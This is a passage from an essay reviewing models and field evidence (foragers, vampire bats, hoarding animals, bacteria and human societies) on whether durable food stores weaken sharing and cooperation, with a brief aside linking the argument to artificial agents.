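Whether giving food benefits the rich forager also depends on timing. Before the hunt, the poor forager has a 60 per cent chance of bringing back two units, so feeding her is an investment. Once she has come back with nothing, the rich forager does better to let her die. If the rich one has just had a successful hunt, for example, her chance of survival is 0.91 if she keeps her store of 5 units and 0.88 if she rescues her partner. As with ordinary insurance, the two have to agree to share before they know who will need help.

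Several arrangements work when the transfer comes first. The rich forager can equalize the two stores each day, give a single unit to a partner who has none, or lend a unit that the borrower returns only if her hunt succeeds. All of them fail when both stores are empty, because neither forager has anything to hand over in advance.

### What a player can secure alone

A store makes a partner less necessary by raising the *fallback payoff*, which is what an agent can secure alone if cooperation ends. The same quantity matters in models without food or stocks. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) models two players who face a series of dangers, and if one dies, the other continues alone. Neither player reacts to what the other does. Even if refusing to help is always safer in a single step, cooperation can win over a long enough series, provided that two cooperators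 are more likely to both survive a step than any other pair is, and more likely than a loner is to survive it.

In *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, Salagnac and Wakeley (2021) let players stop cooperating partway through and found that cooperation does best when a player left alone is unlikely to survive. Even then, a player often does better by refusing to cooperate in the last few steps. In one of their examples, a player survives each step with probability 0.97 if both cooperate, 0.99 if only the partner cooperates, and 0.94 if only the player cooperates.

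For 50 steps with a partner who always cooperates, their formula gives a player who always cooperates a 7.8 per cent chance of reaching the end, and one who never cooperates a 7.1 per cent chance, if a loner survives each step with probability 0.90. If that probability is 0.97, the chances are 22 and 31 per cent, so never cooperating is much better. The dangers and the effects of helping are the same in both cases. A store of food would plausibly have a similar effect to making solitary life safer, although these models don't include one.

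Partners may also differ in how much they produce. Lanchier and Reed (2017), in *The role of cooperation in spatially explicit economical systems*, studied agents that earn lasting coins at different rates, spend them at the same rate and die if they have none when a payment is due. Agents must give coins to poorer neighbours, so the model can test whether sharing helps but not whether agents would choose to share.

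Lanchier and Reed proved that if the agents together earn more than they spend and start with enough coins, they are at least as likely to all survive with perfect sharing as without it. The break-even point is the same as in the foragers' model, where a forager with p = 0.5 finds one unit a day on average and eats one. Below that point, sharing can be harmful. Suppose that two agents start with 5 coins each, and that one earns 1.2 coins for every coin it spends while the other earns 0.5. Alone, the better earner has a 67 per cent chance of surviving for ever and the other has none. With perfect sharing, the expected number of permanent survivors falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because the weaker agent drains the stronger one's stock before dying.

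Even when a pair earns more than it spends, one member may prefer to leave. If the better earner made 1.8 coins instead of 1.2, perfect sharing would give the pair at least a 75 per cent chance of both surviving, whereas the weaker agent would certainly die without a partner. But sharing would lower the better earner's own chance of survival from 97 per cent to at most 93. A durable stock lets such an agent do well alone, even when the partnership benefits the pair as a whole.

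### If need does not recur

Blume and Ritzberger's foragers can store food for ever but still have to eat every day, so even one with a large stock runs a small risk of starving, which a partner can reduce. If the foragers never needed to eat, they would live for ever, and neither a store nor a partner would make any difference to them. The model would then predict indifference between keeping food and giving it all away, and what an agent did with its stock would depend on its other goals.

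An agent might aim to own as much as possible. If every unit is worth the same to it, however many it has, the curve is a straight line again, and exchanging surpluses has no net benefit. Removing recurring need therefore harms this kind of cooperation more than making food last does, since longer-lasting food only shrinks the gain for foragers with a reasonable store.

A stock that grows unpredictably can restore a reason to pool. Suppose two farmers each have 100 sacks of grain, and none of it is eaten or spoils. One gains 50 per cent in the first year and loses 50 per cent in the second, while the other does the reverse. Each ends with 75 sacks (100 × 1.5 × 0.5). If they combine their grain and divide it equally after each harvest, each ends with 100.

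Peters and Adamou (2022) worked out the general case in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*. If a stock has an average growth rate of μ and random swings of size σ, a lone agent's stock grows in the long run at μ − σ²/2. If N agents whose swings are independent repeatedly pool their stocks and divide them equally, each agent's stock grows at μ − σ²/(2N). With μ = 0.15 and σ² = 0.2, the values in one of their simulations, the rate is 0.05 for a lone agent and 0.10 for each member of a pair. Each further partner adds less, and no group can exceed 0.15.

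Whether this gives an agent a reason to cooperate depends on how it values wealth. Pooling benefits an agent that cares about long-run growth, but not one that wants only to maximize the expected size of its stock, because pooling leaves that expectation unchanged. Caring about growth implies diminishing returns, since a doubling counts equally for rich and poor, so an extra sack matters less to the rich. Peters and Adamou also assume that nobody can leave the pool. A member that has just had a good year could keep more by leaving before the division, and their model has no punishment to stop it.

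## Animals that share food and animals that hoard it

Vampire bats, unlike Blume and Ritzberger's foragers, cannot store their food. They live on blood and starve after about two nights without feeding. Squirrels, jays and tits can survive the winter partly on food they hid in autumn. If premise 2 is right, these hoarders should depend less on companions for food.

### Who feeds whom among vampire bats

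A vampire bat that has fed can regurgitate some of the blood for a hungry roost-mate. Carter and Wilkinson (2013) point out in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that a bat usually comes home with either a large meal or none. A donor can therefore soon need food itself, as premise 1 requires.

Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, concluded that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate. Fieldwork in Costa Rica produced 110 observations of sharing, 70 per cent of which were of mothers feeding their pups. In 21 other cases, Wilkinson knew how the two bats were related and how often they roosted together. Sixteen of these involved close relatives and only one involved unrelated bats. All 21 pairs had roosted together more than 60 per cent of the time.

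The evidence for reciprocity between unrelated bats came mainly from a small experiment. Wilkinson housed nine bats from two populations together, withheld food from one bat each night, and watched it for two hours among companions that had eaten. In 12 of the 13 feedings, the donor came from the hungry bat's own population. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat that it had fed earlier, and on four of them it did. That was more often than chance would predict, but the sample was small.

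Other biologists proposed explanations that did not require reciprocity. Bats might mistake companions for relatives, feed everyone in a roost where many are related, or give in to harassment. To test these ideas, Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, fasted 20 captive bats one at a time over two years and recorded 204 cases of sharing. The bats had lived in one cage for years, so they all knew each other. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it received from that bat. Kinship had no detectable effect of its own once Carter and Wilkinson allowed for help received, grooming and the donor's sex. Unrelated bats made up 64 per cent of the sharing pairs, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship.

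Harassment also fits the evidence poorly, because bats can easily turn away a beggar and donors started most of the feedings. The evidence also counts against indiscriminate feeding, since wild bats favoured kin even among regular roost-mates and captive bats had consistent partners. But this explanation is harder to dismiss. By one calculation, feeding any roost-mate benefits the donor's genes if average relatedness in the roost is above 0.05, and Carter and Wilkinson give estimates of 0.03 to 0.11 for wild groups.

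A hungry bat received blood from four donors on average, and the size of a gift was only weakly related to what the recipient had last given the donor, so the bats were not playing tit for tat. Giving and receiving balanced much more clearly over the whole two years. This resembles Leimar and Bshary's model, in which animals keep a running account, more than Whitlock and colleagues' model, in which they remember one round.

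Having several donors helps a vampire bat when one of them is missing. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015) describes an experiment in which researchers fasted each of 14 females six times, with 28 possible donors. For part of the experiment, they removed or fasted the bats that had fed her before, including close relatives. According to a news summary, *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates* (2015), bats that had fed non-relatives received more food from outside their families when they needed it. Having many partners therefore gave these bats some of the protection that a squirrel gets from stored food.

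Bats also become choosier about whom they feed when giving seems riskier. In *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017) put the hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor, so donors had to leave their dark roost to feed it. Donations became smaller, rarer and more biased towards relatives. The c/b rule predicts this if the added risk raises c and feeding relatives brings a benefit that does not depend on being fed in return.

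### How strangers become partners

In Whitlock and colleagues' model, a newcomer to reciprocity has to feed strangers who may never repay it. Real bats seem to reduce this risk by offering strangers a smaller favor before they share blood. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, brought together 19 females from one site in Panama and 8 from another. They kept strangers in pairs or groups of four, later merged all the bats into one group, and ran 638 fasting trials over 15 months.

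Grooming developed in 78 per cent of the possible new relationships between wild-caught female bats, but food sharing in only 16 per cent. Before one bat first fed another, the recipient had usually been grooming the donor more and more often. This increase stopped after the first donation. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with fewer than five expected by chance. Carter and colleagues interpret the pattern as "raising the stakes", meaning that partners begin with small favours and move on to larger ones if the small ones go well.

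Strangers also began sharing sooner when they had nobody else to rely on. Among the pairs that came to share, the first donation took 18 days on average in the small cages and 232 days in the large group, where familiar companions were available. An existing partner gives a bat something to fall back on, and stored food might similarly reduce its interest in making new partners. However, the experiment varied the supply of companions, not stored food. The small cages also forced strangers into close contact, which may explain part of the difference.

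The newest study, *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024), used video of the first six hours that 35 of these pairs spent together. Early sniffing, licking and fighting poorly predicted which pairs would later cooperate. A bond therefore seems to depend more on the following weeks than on the first few hours.

None of these experiments shows that a bat gives less to a partner because that partner failed to repay it. In 2013 Carter and Wilkinson described the test that would settle the matter, in which researchers prevent a particular partner from returning food and see whether donations to it fall. In 2020 Carter and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes the wider question of strict reciprocity in animals as unsettled and reports growing interest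 in alternatives.

Vampire bats may also benefit from their bonds in ways other than sharing blood. They spend about 14 times as long grooming each other as four other group-living bat species do, according to *Social Grooming in Bats*, and grooming can't be stored. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, found that bonded females tended to meet while foraging. If such meetings help them find food, a bat that could store blood would still benefit from its partners.

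Perishable food and frequent hunger are not enough to produce sharing. Wild male vampire bats eat the same blood as females and starve as quickly, but they form no stable associations and do not share food, whereas captive males that live with the same companions for years do share. When Carter and Wilkinson housed five females from widely separated sites in Trinidad together, the bats begged from one another within five weeks but never shared. Other bats eat insects, fruit or nectar, which do not keep well either, yet *Reciprocity*, a review of animal helping, states that vampire bats are the only bats that regurgitate food for others.

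### Why an animal hides food that others can steal

Seeds and nuts last for months, but storing them helps an animal only if it recovers them. Some species guard one large *larder*. Others, called *scatter-hoarders*, hide small, unguarded caches over a wide area. According to Stanford's *Hoarding Food*, a Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, may store more than 30,000 pine seeds in a season, in caches of four or five.

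Malte Andersson and John Krebs, in *On the evolution of hoarding behaviour* (1978), asked when natural selection would favour this work in an animal that lives in a group. Let c be the cost of storing an item and b its value when somebody eats it in winter. The hoarder recovers the item with probability h, and each other member of the group finds it with probability n. The hoarder can expect to gain hb − c from it, while a groupmate that stores nothing can expect nb. The hoarder does better than the groupmate when

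c/b < h − n.

This condition has the same form as the one for reciprocity, except that the hoarder's advantage in finding its own food replaces the chance that a partner returns a favour. If every animal is equally likely to find the item, h − n is zero and the idle groupmate always does better than the hoarder. A hoarder therefore needs some advantage in recovering its food, such as a good memory for hiding places or a larder it can defend.

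Many hoarders seem to lose too much food to theft for this explanation to be complete. *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior* (Vander Wall and Jenkins, 2003) cites reported theft rates of 2 to 30 per cent of caches a day. If those rates stayed constant, thieves would take about 45 per cent of a store in a month at the lower rate, and almost everything within two weeks at the higher one. Theft can therefore make even a nut that would keep for a year effectively perishable for the animal that stored it.

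Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that small, solitary animals with overlapping ranges can tolerate theft from their food stores because they can later steal from their neighbours' stores. They call this *reciprocal pilferage*. Each animal hides and steals food for its own benefit, without giving any away or keeping track of debts.

Such a system need not collapse when some animals stop storing food, as an invented example shows. Ten rodents hide 100 seeds each, and each finds 19 of its own seeds and 9 from each neighbour's caches. Every rodent eats 19 + 81 = 100 seeds, even though thieves took 81 of those it hid. If one stops hiding seeds, it can still steal 81 but loses the 19 it would have recovered. It is worse off unless the effort of hiding 100 seeds outweighs the benefit of eating 19.

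The example also shows how this argument differs from Andersson and Krebs's. Once one rodent has stopped, each of the others eats 91 seeds, 10 more than the cheat. If hiding seeds reduces a rodent's net gain by the equivalent of 15 seeds, the cheat does better than its neighbours but worse than if it had hidden seeds too. Selection favours the cheat if the ten compete mainly with each other, but favours hoarding if they compete with a much larger population. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, likewise found that when winters were severe, hoarding could spread in a group whose members had no memory or other special means of retrieval.

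However, animals do seem to try to prevent theft. In *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010), chickadees moved their caches to places the observer could not see when a familiar flock member was watching. With no observer present, they used all the sites equally. This counts against the idea that flock members store food for common use. It is weaker evidence against reciprocal pilferage, because a bird in such a system still gains from every seed it keeps.

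Larders can be much safer. Researchers marked and tracked spruce cones in a population of red squirrels at Kluane, in Canada. *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels* (2011) reports that 14 per cent of the squirrels stole, but took only 0.3 per cent of the stored cones. When the researchers removed the owners of some territories, younger squirrels with smaller stores were the most likely to steal. The Kluane squirrels come closest to the self-insured forager of premise 2, since each lives on its own stock and defends it against its neighbours.

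### Stores that animals build and defend together

Acorn woodpeckers also defend their food, but in groups. They drill thousands of small holes in a tree and wedge an acorn into each. Such a *granary* can take many years to build and can outlast the birds that began it. A group can guard this many acorns against rival woodpeckers, squirrels and jays, which a lone bird would struggle to do.

A large, lasting granary also makes the territory around it worth fighting for. *Lifetime reproductive benefits of cooperative polygamy vary for males and females*, a study of a Californian population that biologists have followed since 1968, describes young birds that stay on their parents' territory and help raise the next brood. When a breeding place opens elsewhere, brothers or sisters may leave together to fill it, then share the territory as breeders. Durable food gives the birds a reason to stay,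 and being in a group helps them take and hold a good site.

This case counts against any general claim that durable resources make animals solitary, but it has limits. The birds that breed alongside one another are usually close relatives, so kin selection may explain much of their cooperation. Vander Wall and Jenkins name acorn woodpeckers and beavers as the exceptions among hoarders, where kinship can explain why animals eat each other's stores. In most years, helpers barely increase the number of young the group raises, and birds stay at home when they cannot breed. Finally, the granary that keeps a family together also gives it a reason to drive all other woodpeckers away.

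### When the shared good itself lasts

Bacteria allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change how long a good lasts while keeping the species the same. Many *Pseudomonas* bacteria release *siderophores*, molecules that bind iron and make it available to cells. Any nearby cell can use them, so they are a *public good*, and a mutant that makes none can use those released by other cells.

Rolf Kümmerli and Sam Brown (2010), in *Molecular and regulatory properties of a public good shape the evolution of cooperation*, studied pyoverdin, a siderophore that cells can reuse. In their model, a longer-lasting molecule greatly reduced the advantage of cheats, but only if producers cut back when enough of it had built up. Their experiments with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* supported this. Non-producing mutants outgrew producers when pyoverdin was short-lived, but not when it lasted, because producers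 then made less of it and the mutants gained little by making none.

Later work supports the same mechanism. In *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations*, Dumas and Kümmerli found that cheats evolved readily where iron was scarce everywhere, and that opportunities to recycle siderophores reduced or removed the cheats' advantage. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) gave bacteria more resources and found that cooperators became more common, because they then gave up less to produce the public good. Blume and Ritzberger's foragers likewise give up little by contributing when their stores are full.

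A lasting good can also help cheats. Allen et al., in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, modelled molecules that drift away from the cells that make them, and found that the rates of drift and decay both affect how widely the benefit spreads. A molecule that breaks down slowly can travel further, so it is more likely to benefit cells unrelated to its producer. Becker, Wienand et al. (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, found that the gain in producers was temporary in growing populations of *Pseudomonas putida*. Once pyoverdin, the shared good, has accumulated, adding more does less good.

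These experiments concern a durable good that everyone can use, whereas premise 2 is about one that its owner can keep. Whether the good is shared or private may matter more than how long it lasts. A squirrel with its own store of food needs less help, while long-lasting pyoverdin in the surrounding liquid makes it easier for bacteria to help each other.

### What storage weakens and what it creates

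Storing food should weaken the kind of cooperation seen in vampire bats, in which an animal with more food than it needs feeds one that has too little. The behaviour of red squirrels and chickadees is consistent with this, although nobody has shown that either would feed its neighbours if it could not store food.

Animals that store food also have to build the granary, fill it and keep thieves out, which a group can often do better than an individual. Whether storage leads to cooperation depends on whether one animal can defend the store alone. A red squirrel can guard a heap of cones by itself and lives alone, while acorn woodpeckers and human families guarding a harvest need help from others.

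Comparisons between species cannot isolate storage as the cause of differences in sharing. Bats and squirrels also differ in diet, lifespan, family life and how often they meet the same neighbours, and any of these could affect whether they share. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which an animal can deliver food to a partner. In a comparison of 15 primate species, the best predictor of giving was how much animals other than the mother cared for the young. Other researchers suggest joint foraging as an explanation.

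Even closely related species are hard to compare. Ravens hide a great deal of food and jackdaws hide very little. In the experiments that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues list, ravens showed no sign of reciprocity, while jackdaws made more choices that fed a partner when the partner approached the food. The two experiments offered the birds different choices and measured different things, so this difference between the species may not support premise 2. Many experiments of this type also never checked whether the animals understood the effects of their choices. A better test would be to prevent some groups of a social, hoarding species from storing food, then compare how often members feed each other in those groups and in groups that can still store it.

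## Food storage and sharing among human foragers and farmers

Some human societies store food for months and others eat almost everything within a few days, so researchers can compare storers with non-storers within a single species. If premise 2 is right, people who can store food should share it less. Societies that store food do seem to share less from day to day, but within a society, the people with full stores are sometimes the most generous.

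### Why foragers give food away

Anthropologists have four main explanations for why foragers feed people outside their own household. The best known is risk pooling through reciprocity, in which hunters share their kills when they succeed and eat from other people's when they fail. *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2002) compares such gifts to insurance premiums and notes that the arrangement is stable only if people stop feeding those who never contribute. This motive should weaken, by premise 2, when meat does not spoil. *The evolution of daily food sharing* (Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi, 2019) describes storage as a way of sharing with one's future self.

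In 1984, the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed another explanation, *tolerated theft*, in which people let others take food because defending it isn't worth the effort and risk. Suppose the last portion of a carcass is worth 1 to a well-fed hunter and 10 to a hungry neighbour. The neighbour would risk more in a fight over it, so the hunter is better off letting it go. If the portion would keep until next week, it might be worth 8 to the hunter, who would then have more reason to defend it. This explanation also predicts less sharing when food keeps, except by people with so much stored that they would hardly miss a portion.

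Explanations of food sharing based on kinship and signalling depend less on spoilage. Kin selection does not require repayment, so storage should reduce sharing within families less than sharing between neighbours. In signalling explanations, a hunter gives meat away to advertise skill or generosity and gains status or allies. Storage might increase this kind of giving, because people can save food for a bigger feast.

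*Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* (Giroux, McCord and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison of 33 hunter-gatherer groups and 13 groups that both forage and farm, in which all four explanations helped account for who shared with whom.

### Immediate return and social storage

In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished two kinds of foraging society. In an *immediate-return* society, people eat what they obtain within a few days and own little that they can't carry. In a *delayed-return* society, they hold rights over things that yield a return later, such as stored food, boats, fish traps or beehives. Woodburn counted the Hadza of Tanzania as an immediate-return society and argued that their sharing was not a form of exchange. People demanded shares of large kills, and a man who often supplied meat did not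 gain a right to anything in return.

Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* (2026) describes an experiment consistent with this picture, in which Hadza participants decided how to divide tokens between themselves and another person. Whether they started with more or less than the other person, their most common choice was to take everything the other person had. They did this in just over 21 per cent of decisions, so they usually left the other person something. Dividing tokens is very different from carrying a carcass into a camp of hungry neighbours, but the result suggests that people can live by sharing without being especially generous, if others can insist on a share. Storage would then threaten sharing mainly by making food easier to withhold.

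Archaeologists such as John O'Shea and Paul Halstead used the term *social storage* for exchanges in which people give away surplus food and gain a claim on help in a later shortage. The giver thus turns a perishable resource into a durable one, but may be unable to collect if the debtor dies, moves away or goes hungry at the same time.

Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019) mention two food-sharing customs in *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*. The Copper Inuit of northern Canada had a system of partnerships that served as insurance against food shortages. The Yámana of Tierra del Fuego sent up smoke signals when they found a stranded whale, inviting people from a wide area to come and eat it. A single family could not have eaten a whole whale, and one of the guests might later find another and share it in return.

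### Daily sharing in 73 societies

Ringen and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether food storage goes with less sharing. They used 73 nonindustrial societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which anthropologists chose to limit the effects of shared ancestry. The descriptions of these societies date from 1634 to 1965, with a median of 1935. For an earlier study, Carol Ember and colleagues had recorded whether the typical household in each society voluntarily gave food to other households daily or almost daily, which was the case in 19 of the 73.

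Related societies may not be independent cases, because they may have inherited the same customs. Ringen and colleagues therefore used a family tree of human populations, built from genetic and linguistic data. Their statistical model allowed closely related societies to resemble each other in sharing, with the resemblance falling exponentially with distance on the tree. It made a similar allowance for the date of each description. The model estimated how the chance of daily sharing varied with each of ten traits, including storage, livestock and trade, with the others held constant.

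The table shows the main results, with effect sizes in standardized units. The effect sizes for livestock, community size and hunting are for an increase of two standard deviations. The last column shows how each trait would change the chance of daily sharing in a society where that chance was otherwise 50 per cent. The paper reports the percentage for labour, and the others are calculated from the effect sizes.

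| Trait | Effect size | Probability that the effect is in the predicted direction | Chance of daily sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food storage | −1.06 | 0.98 | 13% |
| Reliance on livestock | −1.08 | 0.99 | 12% |
| External trade in food | −0.68 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Larger communities | −0.36 | 0.72 | 34% |
| Social stratification | −0.28 | 0.72 | 38% |
| Reliance on hunting | −0.21 | 0.34 | 41% |
| Daily sharing of labour | +1.14 | above 0.99 | 88% |

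Storage, trade and stratification together reduced the chance of daily sharing from 50 to 2 per cent. Livestock had about the same effect as storage, which makes sense because herders can keep meat fresh by keeping the animal alive. The direction of the storage effect is fairly certain, but its size is less so because the model estimated the effects of ten traits from only 19 societies with daily sharing.

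Two other results fit risk pooling poorly. Risk pooling predicts more sharing in societies that rely on hunting, because hunters' luck varies a great deal. Those societies did share more when the model included only hunting, with an effect size of 0.58, but the association disappeared when the model also included storage and the other traits. Ringen and colleagues point out that few societies both hunt heavily and store food or keep herds, so the data may be unable to separate these effects. Contrary to their expectation, daily sharing was also more common where the climate was more predictable. They suspect that climate is a poor guide to how reliably people bring food home.

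The definition of sharing limits what the study can show about storage. It excludes coerced transfers, and so perhaps some tolerated theft, as well as gifts from the rich to the poor, such as the surplus milk that wealthy Orma herders in Kenya gave away. Storage might replace sharing between equals with a kind of patronage, which the study would not count as sharing.

The study also covers only daily sharing. Ember and colleagues found that customs of sharing beyond the household were very widespread, and that societies were more likely to have them where natural hazards occasionally destroyed food, but those hazards did not predict daily sharing. A granary that holds enough food for a bad week may not be enough after a flood, so people who store food may give up daily sharing but still help each other after a disaster.

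### What tends to arrive with storage

People who store food often settle near it, live in larger communities and become unequal in wealth, and each of these changes could affect sharing. Ringen and colleagues adjusted for community size and stratification, but not for how settled a society was. They suggest that the livestock result may partly reflect unstable groups, since herders who soon separate have little chance to repay one another. If storing societies are more settled, their members have more chances to repay each other, so leaving out settlement probably hides part of any reduction in sharing that storage causes.

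Sharing could also prevent storage. Where neighbours can demand part of any food they see, someone who dries meat for the winter may be doing the work for other people. Comparing societies at one point in time can show that storage and daily sharing seldom occur together, even in distantly related societies, but not whether sharing prevents storage or storage reduces sharing. To find that out, researchers would need to follow societies as they adopted or abandoned storage.

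Ahedo and colleagues' study found almost no link between ecology and sharing, which might seem to contradict this result. They recorded which of 14 sharing practices were present in 22 small-scale societies, 18 in the Americas and 4 in Siberia. The practices included communal feasts, giving on demand and giving to the neediest. They ran 294 statistical tests for links between these practices and climate, geography, population size and ways of getting food. Only one link remained after they corrected for the number of tests. Societies that relied more on livestock were more likely to give food to people of high status, but only one of the three tests of that link detected it. Machine-learning models that used all the variables at once did no better than a guess based on the average.

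Those variables did not include food storage or trade, and the study covered the form sharing took, not how often it happened. The Chipewyan of Canada and the Mundurucú of Brazil had almost the same sharing customs, while the Cubeo and the Tukano, close neighbours in Colombia, had quite different ones. History may explain such customs better than ecology does. But a society could keep its rules about who distributes meat and still share it less often once it had a way to store it. The study is therefore evidence against the broad claim that ecology determines sharing customs, but it has little bearing on premise 2.

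### Luck and theft in the laboratory

Experiments can remove the effects of settlement and inherited wealth. In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues' *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (2012), students controlled characters in a video game. According to *Risk & Sharing*, an account of the experiment, they could hunt on one side of the screen for large but uncertain gains or forage on the other for small, nearly certain ones, and they could give what they obtained to other players. Players shared little after low-risk foraging, but sharing increased sharply over time among those whose returns varied widely.

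In a second experiment, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), players could also try to take food from others, who could resist, though resisting harmed both sides. Many players took food at first but shifted over time to voluntary, reciprocal giving, although the instructions had not suggested it. Some sharing relationships may therefore begin with tolerated theft and shift to reciprocity as people get to know each other.

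These results support premise 1, because people shared when luck varied and players were not all lucky or unlucky at the same time. They support premise 2 only indirectly, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the players' luck but not how long their food lasted. Stored food evens out what a person eats, much as low-risk foraging does, so players with a store might also have shared less. A direct test would let only some groups save food between rounds.

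### Sharing without insurance

The Meriam, who live on an island in the Torres Strait in northern Australia, share a great deal of seafood but don't seem to be insuring one another. Bliege Bird and colleagues tracked 363 catches of fish, shellfish and turtle. The household that made the catch kept all of it in 44 per cent of cases, gave part away in 31 per cent and gave all of it away in 25 per cent.

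Households were much more likely to share large catches, as diminishing returns would predict. The risk of coming home with nothing mattered less. Spearfishing failed half the time, yet people shared only 30 per cent of their successful catches. Collecting shellfish on the reef flat never failed, and people shared 36 per cent of those harvests.

Generous households did not receive more food in return. Over a year, excluding feasts, 118 pairs of households shared turtle meat, and in 106 of those pairs only one household gave. In a sample of eight households, the five that never shared turtle received more fish from others than the three that did. Many Meriam consider it greedy to give in expectation of a return. Bliege Bird and colleagues suggest that some fishers gain status by showing skill, and that gifts may also signal commitment to a relationship.

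The Meriam needed insurance less than most foragers. They bought most of their food from shops, and every household had money from government payments, so they could eat even when they caught nothing. Their case is therefore a weak test of whether people who could starve pool their risks. It is better evidence on premise 4, because people kept sharing even though they had a reliable alternative to each other's catches.

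### When people with stores give more

The Agta, foragers in the Philippines, trade for rice, which keeps well, and share it. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, gave 290 Agta people tokens, each worth a small cup of rice, and photographs of up to ten people from their camp. Participants could keep each token or give it to someone in the photographs. On average they kept 63 per cent, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 per cent. In a second game, the tokens started on other people's photographs and the participant could take them.

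Smith and colleagues estimated that people in a camp whose membership never changed would give away 68 percentage points more of their rice than people in a camp whose membership changed completely. Records of real meals in six camps showed a similar pattern, with clear reciprocity in the three camps that were more stable on average and little in the other three. The more stable camps tended to be nearer to towns, so schools, churches and paid work may have contributed to the difference.

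People also chose partners differently in the games. When giving, they favoured relatives and those who gave to them. When taking, they ignored earlier favours and mostly took from people who had two tokens instead of one, as tolerated theft predicts.

People with stored rice were more generous than those without, who kept 9.5 percentage points more in the giving game and took 10.4 points more in the taking game. Smith and colleagues explain that a household with its own supply loses less by giving.

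Farmers near Mount Kenya also seem to give most when their stores are full. Giroux and colleagues surveyed 315 households, of which 181 had given or received goods as support in the past year. Maize, beans and cooking fat, which all keep fairly well, were among the most common gifts. Giving exceeded receiving by the most in December and March, probably because households had recently refilled their stores. The researchers inferred this from harvest times and did not measure the stores. Poorer households and those in drier areas received more relative to what they gave. So did households that had lived in the area longer, perhaps because they had built up more claims on their neighbours.

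These findings are compatible with the comparison of 73 societies. A full store makes it easier to give food away today, but being able to store food reduces the need for a partner over the years. Blume and Ritzberger's foragers showed both effects, since they gained little from a partner when rich but shared least when poor. A society might therefore share less after it learned to store food, even if its best-supplied members always gave the most.

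### Stores that people fill and guard together

Ringen and colleagues counted household stores, communal granaries and stores run by political leaders as storage, so their result does not show whether a communal store has the same effect as a private one. Adding grain to a communal store is a way of sharing it, even if nobody hands food to a neighbour.

Households that store food together can also manage with smaller reserves. If the harvests of n households vary independently and by the same amount, their average harvest varies less than a single household's by a factor of √n, so four households with a common store need only about half as large a reserve each. The reserve is about a fifth smaller if their harvests are correlated at 0.5, and no smaller if their harvests always rise and fall together. People whose food keeps well therefore still have a reason to pool it, as long as their harvests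 don't all fail at the same time.

A common store also tempts households to contribute too little. In a group of ten, a household that adds a sack of grain may get only a tenth of it back. *Food for All* (2015), a computer model by the archaeologist Andreas Angourakis and colleagues, explores when agents facing this dilemma come to cooperate in storing food.

Some communities avoid part of the problem by sharing only the protection of their stores. In southern Morocco, Amazigh villagers built fortified granaries in which each family had its own locked room and a guard watched over the whole building. Stored water can require cooperation too. Some farmers in Giroux and colleagues' survey draw on a common reservoir with shared pumps. Others get water piped from a river through projects whose members make rules for dividing it and penalize misuse.

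People who store food still need other people's labour, as farmers do at harvest. In Ringen and colleagues' study, societies that shared labour every day were much more likely to share food every day, which may mean that people exchange labour for food.

### Stored grain and hierarchy

Food that keeps is also easier for others to seize. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that cereals encouraged hierarchy because rulers could tax them easily. Farmers must harvest grain within a short season and store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Farmers can leave cassava, by contrast, in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Mayshar and colleagues found that hierarchy was associated with growing cereals, not with productive land in general.

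A durable stock of food may make its owner less independent. A farmer with a full granary may not need food from her neighbours, but she needs protection from thieves, and whoever provides it can demand part of the grain. Many people may then work together, though some will have little choice about doing so.

Inequality can arise without farming. On the northwest coast of North America, foragers who dried and stored salmon lived in ranked societies with hereditary nobles and slaves. In *Novel phylogenetic methods reveal that resource-use intensification drives the evolution of "complex" societies*, Ringen, Martin and Jaeggi (2021) argue that more intensive use of resources drove hierarchy, and that the historical record contradicts simple accounts in which agriculture produced it. Ahedo and colleagues cite a case from the Kalahari desert, where access to domestic animals and water-storing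 melons led to inequality in wealth.

Inequality can in turn weaken reciprocity, as in Whitlock and colleagues' model, because a partner who is usually rich gains little from reciprocating. A store that lasts for years, or that parents can pass on to their children, tends to keep the same households rich. Storage could therefore reduce sharing between households even where every household still has bad years.

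## Savings and money as substitutes for mutual help

Money keeps better than grain and buys almost anything, so of all the things people own, it comes closest to the lasting value that premise 3 attributes to artificial agents. If stored food reduces mutual help, money might reduce it further. But money is useful only while other people accept it, so people who save money depend more on others than people who store grain.

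### Locke on spoilage and money

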